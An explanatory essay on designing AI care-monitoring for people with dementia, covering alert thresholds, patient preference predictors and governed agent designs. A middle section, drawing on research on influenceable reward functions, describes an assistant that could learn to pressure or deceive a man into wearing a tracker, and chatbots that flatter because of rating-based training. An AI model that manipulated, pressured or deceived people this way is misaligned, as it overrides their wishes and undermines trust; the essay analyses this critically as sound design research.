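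He should give copies to Tom, the rest of the family and his doctor. In *Sharing Patient Technology Preferences With Dementia Care Networks* (Berridge, Turner and colleagues, 2025), 30 of 32 clinicians said they would want their patients' Let's Talk Tech reports, and ten of 15 carers wanted to share them with relatives. One carer in the earlier pilot was glad to have had the conversation because her partner had three children who weren't hers, and she thought there might be trouble when "push comes to shove".

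## How an AI system should weigh past and present wishes

Whoever designs or installs a monitoring system decides in advance, often without noticing, how much a person's past and present wishes each count, because the software follows its settings. A daughter can instead read her father's instruction, see how he is today and then decide.

### Where software already weighs wishes

Someone has to decide how likely a fall must be before the software sends an alert, and who receives it. A lower threshold favours safety over being left alone. The Englishman who told his mother off for opening her front door knew about it only because the app showed him that she had opened it.

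What the system stores also matters. If a tracker deletes the record of each walk once the man is home, his family can't use it to reproach him the next week for where he went.

Newer systems can also try to persuade. If the man puts his tracker in the drawer, a voice assistant could remind him to wear it, ask what is wrong or mention how worried his daughter gets. Viranda, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants*, tested an assistant that held 473 conversations, averaging six minutes each, with 80 older adults over three days. It drew on motivational interviewing, a counselling method for helping people change their habits. The assistant did not deal with trackers, but a technique that gets someone to exercise might also get the man to wear one.

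### A threshold for alerts

Suppose the woman in the camera case stirs at night, and software estimates the chance *p* that she will fall. *H* is the harm a fall would do if nobody came, and *C* is the harm of intruding on her, for instance by showing live video of her on her daughter's phone. A simple rule is to send an alert when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*.

If *p* is 2% and *H* is 100, on an invented scale, the expected harm is 0.02 × 100 = 2. The software sends the alert if the intrusion counts as a harm of 1 on the same scale, but not if it counts as 5. The chance must be above 1% in the first case and above 5% in the second. At 2%, 49 of every 50 alerts would intrude on her unnecessarily.

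A better sensor would improve the estimate of *p* but would not settle the value of *C*, and whoever chooses that value decides whether the picture opens. When she signed the statement, the woman might have put *C* at 5 or much higher. Now that she waves at the camera, she might put it at 1. Her daughter, who isn't on the screen, might put it at 0.1, and a night carer might count only the walk down the corridor.

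Averaging her past and present valuations still means choosing between them, because the average of 5 and 1 is 3, which blocks the alert, as she earlier wished. More generally, if her earlier valuation gets a share *w* of the weight, *C* is 5*w* + 1(1 − *w*), or 1 + 4*w*. This exceeds 2, and so blocks the alert, whenever *w* is more than a quarter. If she meant her earlier refusal to be absolute, no ordinary number for *C* can represent what she wanted.

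*H* is also easy to get wrong, because it should include only the harm that an alert would prevent. Alerts are better at bringing help sooner than at preventing falls. If an alert would prevent a third of the harm, its expected benefit drops from 2 to about 0.7, which doesn't justify an intrusion given a weight of even 1. A company that enters the full harm of a broken hip will build a system that intrudes too often.

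The harm also depends on who finds out. If the woman rates the harm of a nurse knowing that she is up as 1, and of her son knowing as 5, the same 2% chance justifies telling the nurse but not the son. Viranda and colleagues found that people's comfort with sharing information varied with the type of data and the recipient. Participants were generally more comfortable with a voice assistant using their data than with clinicians or carers receiving it. They were older adults in general, not people with dementia, and they may not have clearly understood where a voice assistant's data goes. Still, a single setting for "sharing" would not match many of their preferences.

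### Predicting what the person would have chosen

If the woman had left no statement, a developer might use a preference predictor, which is software that estimates what a person who lacks capacity would have chosen. So far, researchers have developed these predictors for decisions about medical treatment.

Annette Rid and David Wendler made the first formal proposal in 2014, as Funer and Hempeler (2026) recount in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*. Rid and Wendler suggested asking large numbers of people what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations, and recording their age, education, religion and other characteristics. A statistical model would then estimate what a particular patient would most likely choose. Doctors and relatives could use the estimate as an aid to discussion, as a default that applies unless the surrogate objects, or as a stronger default set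 aside only for compelling reasons.

Critics objected that this treats a patient as a member of a group. In response, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) wrote *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, which proposes further training a large language model on material from one person, such as emails, blog posts, medical records and answers to hypothetical questions. Others could question this "digital psychological twin" when the person could no longer answer.

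The case for predictors rests largely on how often people guess wrong. Funer and Hempeler cite a systematic review in which surrogates misjudged their relatives' wishes in about a third of hypothetical treatment decisions. That is clearly better than chance for a yes-or-no choice, although *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* puts surrogates no higher than chance. Surrogates may not even be trying to guess. In written answers to a national survey about end-of-life care, Goldberg, Macis and colleagues (2025) found that surrogates often decided by the stage of dementia, the quality of life they perceived and their own experiences.

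Software predicts people's treatment wishes about as well as those close to them do, and sometimes better. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used data on 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether they would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. The best model was right 70.6% of the time, and all three models did better than the participants' partners. That accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how many participants wanted resuscitation, because if 70% of a group want it, a program that always answers "yes" will be right 70% of the time.

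Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, gave the language model GPT-4 a set of choices between two cancer treatments and asked it to predict further ones. It was right about 70% of the time with 28 examples, but only 53% with five. The 50 patients were synthetic, generated from real patients' answers, and OpenAI has since released far more capable models.

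The newest results are higher. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype that learns from their responses to a series of scenarios. Agreement may overstate accuracy, because seeing a recommendation and the reasons for it may persuade people to accept it. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which a model with access to interviews predicted people's attitudes and preferences with about 85% accuracy, which is close to how consistently people repeat their own answers two weeks later.

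None of these tests was about cameras or trackers. Even a very accurate predictor would face several objections.

Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that a personalised predictor adds nothing if the person's messages express a relevant view, because relatives could read the messages. If the messages contain no such view, the model uses patterns from the general population, in wording that sounds like the person. Marchegiani would instead have software search the messages and show the relevant ones word for word, with their date and context.

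For decisions about monitoring, searching for what a person has said in the past is a better idea than predicting what she would choose. Suppose the search turned up an old email in which a woman complained about a hospital ward where strangers saw her in her nightdress. Her daughter would learn why her mother might refuse a camera, which she could not learn from a prediction that her mother was "78% likely to refuse". Earp and colleagues had replied to earlier critics that a predictor could also cite an email as its reason, which people could then check. But if people have to check the email anyway, the prediction adds little beyond finding it.

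*Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) points out that medical records often contain less about what marginalised patients want. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have orders against resuscitation, partly because of historical mistrust of medicine. A model trained on such records could mistake distrust for a wish to have every possible treatment.

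A prediction also lacks the authority of a decision. Funer and Hempeler, following Buchanan and Brock, argue that signing a directive is an act of will and not just evidence of what someone would prefer. Dworkin similarly required an actual decision. So a predicted refusal of a camera should count for less than the woman's signed refusal, even if the prediction is almost certainly right.

The main objection here is that predictors are mostly designed to recover the wishes of the past self. Earp and colleagues want to recover the preferences someone held when they were last autonomous, although they agree that others should ask about the person's current attitudes, which may deserve weight in their own right. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* distinguishes what a person would have decided from whether that should settle the matter. Even a perfect predictor would establish only what the person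 would have decided. In the camera case, the family already has that in writing and still hasn't settled what to do.

Models that predict a person's wishes may also reproduce healthy people's fear of dementia. *Relating to the end of life through advance care planning* describes people whose ideas about their future care reflected an image of dementia as dehumanising, which may not match how people with advanced dementia experience it. Many relatives found it hard to choose between established preferences and present wishes. A model trained on answers people gave before they had dementia would favour the established preferences while appearing neutral.

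The Singapore prototype treats priorities as shifting with the situation and shows which values led to each suggestion. Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, propose also using predictions in best-interests decisions, where a prediction would be one consideration among several. But if the person can still take part, *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* is right that no inferred preference should replace what they say now.

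### When the system can change the wish

An AI system that talks to someone every day may change the wishes that a predictor would only estimate. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their example, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order her fast food. If the assistant is supposed to do what Alice wants, its designers must decide whether it should follow her earlier or her later wishes.

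Researchers often describe a learning system with a Markov decision process, in which the system takes an action, the action changes the situation, and a fixed reward function scores the result. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change as well. The system's actions can affect θ, which stands for a person's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions.

To simplify their notation, let *R*(θ, *a*) be how good action *a* seems to someone in state θ. If θ₀ is the person's state of mind at the start and θₜ is their state on day *t*, designers could train the system to maximise either of these totals:

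- **Present scoring:** *R*(θ₀, *a*₀) + *R*(θ₁, *a*₁) + *R*(θ₂, *a*₂) + …, so that the person judges each day's action as they are that day.
- **Initial scoring:** *R*(θ₀, *a*₀) + *R*(θ₀, *a*₁) + *R*(θ₀, *a*₂) + …, so that the person as they were at the start judges everything.

Present scoring can reward a system for changing the person, even though it sounds respectful. Suppose a voice assistant can either offer the man his tracker once each morning and accept his refusal, or press him until he gives in. He rates a morning with a single offer at 0. He rates each of the first seven mornings of pressing at −3, but then he gets used to it and starts to enjoy the attention, so he rates each later morning at +2.

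Pressing him scores −21 over the first week, but −21 + (23 × 2) = +25 over 30 mornings, which is more than the 0 for leaving him alone. Training that maximised his satisfaction over a month would therefore favour pressing him, even though nobody had asked for that.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a simple class of cases in which the person's state of mind can change once and not change back. Present scoring rewards the system for causing the change if the scoring period is long enough and the person would give higher average scores after the change than the system could ever earn without it.

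Shortening the period helps with this kind of influence but can encourage another. If only this morning counts, the assistant's best tactic may be to tell the man that the tracker is just his watch, because he won't stop trusting the assistant until later. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets clicks at first but makes readers more sceptical over time.

A company can make a monitoring device seem more accepted without changing anyone's mind about it. If the company counts every removed device as a failure, a ceiling sensor will look much better than a wristband because nobody can take the sensor off. Kadem and colleagues consider room sensors best suited to advanced dementia, partly because they work without the person's cooperation.

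Initial scoring avoids rewarding the system for making someone easier to please, but it can hold people to wishes they no longer have. In the camera case, a system scored by the woman's old refusal would keep the camera off however much she came to want it on. If she could switch it on herself, the system might score highest partly by reminding her every evening that strangers could be watching. In the tracker case, the man's earlier agreement would justify pressing him to accept the tracker every morning for years, because his present distress would not count. So both ways of scoring could lead an assistant to wear him down.

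Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. One evaluates everything by the preferences the person ends up with, which leaves the system free to shape those preferences. They think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this objective, and that this may help explain why chatbots flatter people. Another uses the preferences the person would have developed without the system, which would separate changes caused by the system from those caused by dementia.

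Jongsma and Sergeant disagree about whether changes in a person's values caused by dementia should count. Jongsma would disregard them because the person didn't choose them. Sergeant replies that everyone's values come largely from parents, education and chance, and that others respect those values because the person affirms them. Mathematics can't settle the disagreement, because Carroll and colleagues show that the same formal structure can describe influence that seems sinister or welcome, depending on the story behind it.

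Their most cautious objective allows an action only if, in every state of mind the person might reach, the person would rate the results at least as highly as if the system did nothing. An objection from any one of these states is enough to rule out an action, so the objective often permits only inaction. They conclude that there may be no ideal objective, but they are cautiously hopeful about finding acceptable ones, because people manage to help each other without a theory of how to weigh changing wishes.

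A sensible precaution is for the company not to train its assistant on whether people accept a tracking device. The assistant could offer the tracker in a fixed, honest sentence, and the company could judge the assistant on whether the person understood the offer and whether it respected their answer.

### Permission for one decision at a time

Some recent designs do not let the language model decide which actions are permitted. *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care* (Medda and Gong, 2026) describes software for coordinating care at home. A language model interprets events and proposes an action, but a separate program with fixed rules decides whether the action may go ahead.

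That program checks whether the person has consented to this action, for this purpose, at this time and with this recipient. It also checks that the people involved have the right roles, that someone has given any approval the action needs, and that the data are good enough. Each check gives a 1 or a 0, and the program multiplies them, so a single 0, such as one for missing consent, blocks the action whatever its likely benefit.

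The software then ranks the remaining options by expected benefit minus weighted penalties for potential harm, workload and uncertainty. Medda and Gong insist that the weights are a policy matter and that the model must not invent them. This partly answers the question about *C*, because the organisation that runs the service sets the equivalent numbers. But their formula has no separate term for privacy. Once someone has consented, privacy affects the ranking only if the service counts intrusion as a harm, whereas staff workload always counts.

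The design also limits what the software may do on its own. It can record an event, suggest a review or give a reminder that the care plan allows. It needs a named person's approval to share a summary, and it can never restrain anyone, change their medication or refuse them a service. Emergencies follow procedures that people have set in advance.

Suppose the man lets his daughter see his location when he is late, and later says she mustn't. The software would block messages to her and use another route the service had approved, such as a professional responder. His permission for the responder could remain because it is recorded separately.

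Medda and Gong tested the design on 18 simulated situations, including one in which someone withdraws permission to contact a relative. The full system handled all 18 correctly. A simple system that reacted to each event got two right, and one without a lasting memory got one right. When Medda and Gong removed the store of current permissions and roles, the software contacted the relative anyway. No patients took part, and Medda and Gong wrote both the rules and the situations, so the test shows that the software does what they intended but not that it improves care.

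The software rightly does not judge capacity itself. It checks a record of the person's capacity and wishes for a particular decision, which only an authorised human can amend. But this means a refusal could take too long to take effect. If a man pushes his tracker away at seven in the morning and nobody records it until the afternoon, the software will treat him as willing until then. It would be better to let any apparent refusal pause the tracking at once, and to require a human only to restart it.

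In an article for the industry, IEEE AgeTech recommends separate switches for each type of data, so that someone could accept activity monitoring at night but refuse sound recording by day. It also suggests a short explanation whenever a new feature starts collecting data. Both are good ideas. But the article also describes tools that give people a brief cognitive test and pass the decision to a proxy if they score too low. This contradicts the principle that capacity should be assessed separately for each decision. A woman might not know what year it is and still know that she doesn't want a microphone by her bed. If she scores low, the system should bring in someone to help her and leave her switch working.

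Vilor-Tejedor and colleagues suggest that software use "check-in" prompts instead of continuous monitoring, and refer the matter to a professional when it detects distress or confusion. They also warn that summaries of someone's behaviour can "speak for" them. A message to the daughter that reads "settled night, no concerns" might be accurate about falls but omit that her mother twice covered the lens with a cloth. The software should report such gestures as they happened, without treating them as meaningless.

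### Four rules for the two cases

Designers still need a rule for when past and present wishes conflict. Each of the following is simple enough to build:

| Rule | Camera case | Tracker case | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The earlier instruction wins | The camera comes down | The family keeps putting the tracker on | Present distress and contentment don't count |
| The present wish wins | The camera stays | The tracker stays off | It rewards whoever can produce acceptance |
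| Either refusal blocks | The camera comes down | The tracker stays off | People may lose protection they once wanted or now accept |
| Least intrusive option, then a human decides | A sensor without images replaces the camera while someone reviews the case | The family tries an easier tracker, then someone reviews the case | It takes time and depends on who decides |

**Putting the earlier instruction first** makes planning worthwhile. It also means the daughter gains nothing by coaxing her mother into liking the camera. But the woman may be left lying on the floor to protect privacy she no longer misses, and the man faces a struggle every morning. The rule also doesn't help the many people who never wrote anything. A company might be tempted to use a predictor for them, which would treat a guess as if it were the person's own decision.

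**Following the present wish** spares the man the struggle and leaves the woman with a camera that doesn't bother her. But the present wish can be hard to determine. Software can detect that the man has taken off the tracker, but not why, and it can't detect much when the woman goes to sleep. If silence counts as a yes, the rule will nearly always favour devices that people don't notice.

**Letting either a past or present refusal block monitoring** is the easiest rule to check, and it prevents anyone from undoing a person's earlier refusal by persuading them today. But it treats doing nothing as safe, which is also the weakness of the most cautious objective that Carroll and colleagues consider. If the man's family would lock him in without monitoring, the rule could end his walks even though it is meant to protect his freedom.

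Trying the least intrusive option first and then asking a human works best in both cases. The woman would get help after a fall without anyone seeing her in bed, and the man could carry a pocket tracker that sends his position only if he is more than an hour late. If he still refused, someone who doesn't receive his data would talk to him and his family and decide what to do.

This rule has drawbacks. Reviews take time that families and care homes may not have, and the person who decides may be the one who bought the device. Installing a less intrusive sensor can also be a first step towards installing a camera. And the software needs a default response for events that happen at night, before anyone has done a review.

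In the meantime, it makes sense to pause whatever a person refuses, except in emergencies that people have defined beforehand. The woman's camera would stay off while the other sensor ran. If the man left his tracker in the drawer, the assistant would offer it once, then let him go. If he wasn't back after an hour on a freezing day, it would alert the person he had named, who would look for him.

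Developers can test whether a language model follows such a rule. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) tested four models on the same medical cases with 13 versions of what the patient valued, including one with no stated preferences. The models recommended a treatment and scored how aggressive it was. A test for monitoring could keep the night's events the same and change only the old statement, the woman's present behaviour, or whether the request came from her, her daughter or a nurse. If the model recommended the camera whenever the daughter asked and the sensor whenever the mother did, it would be deferring to whoever made the request.
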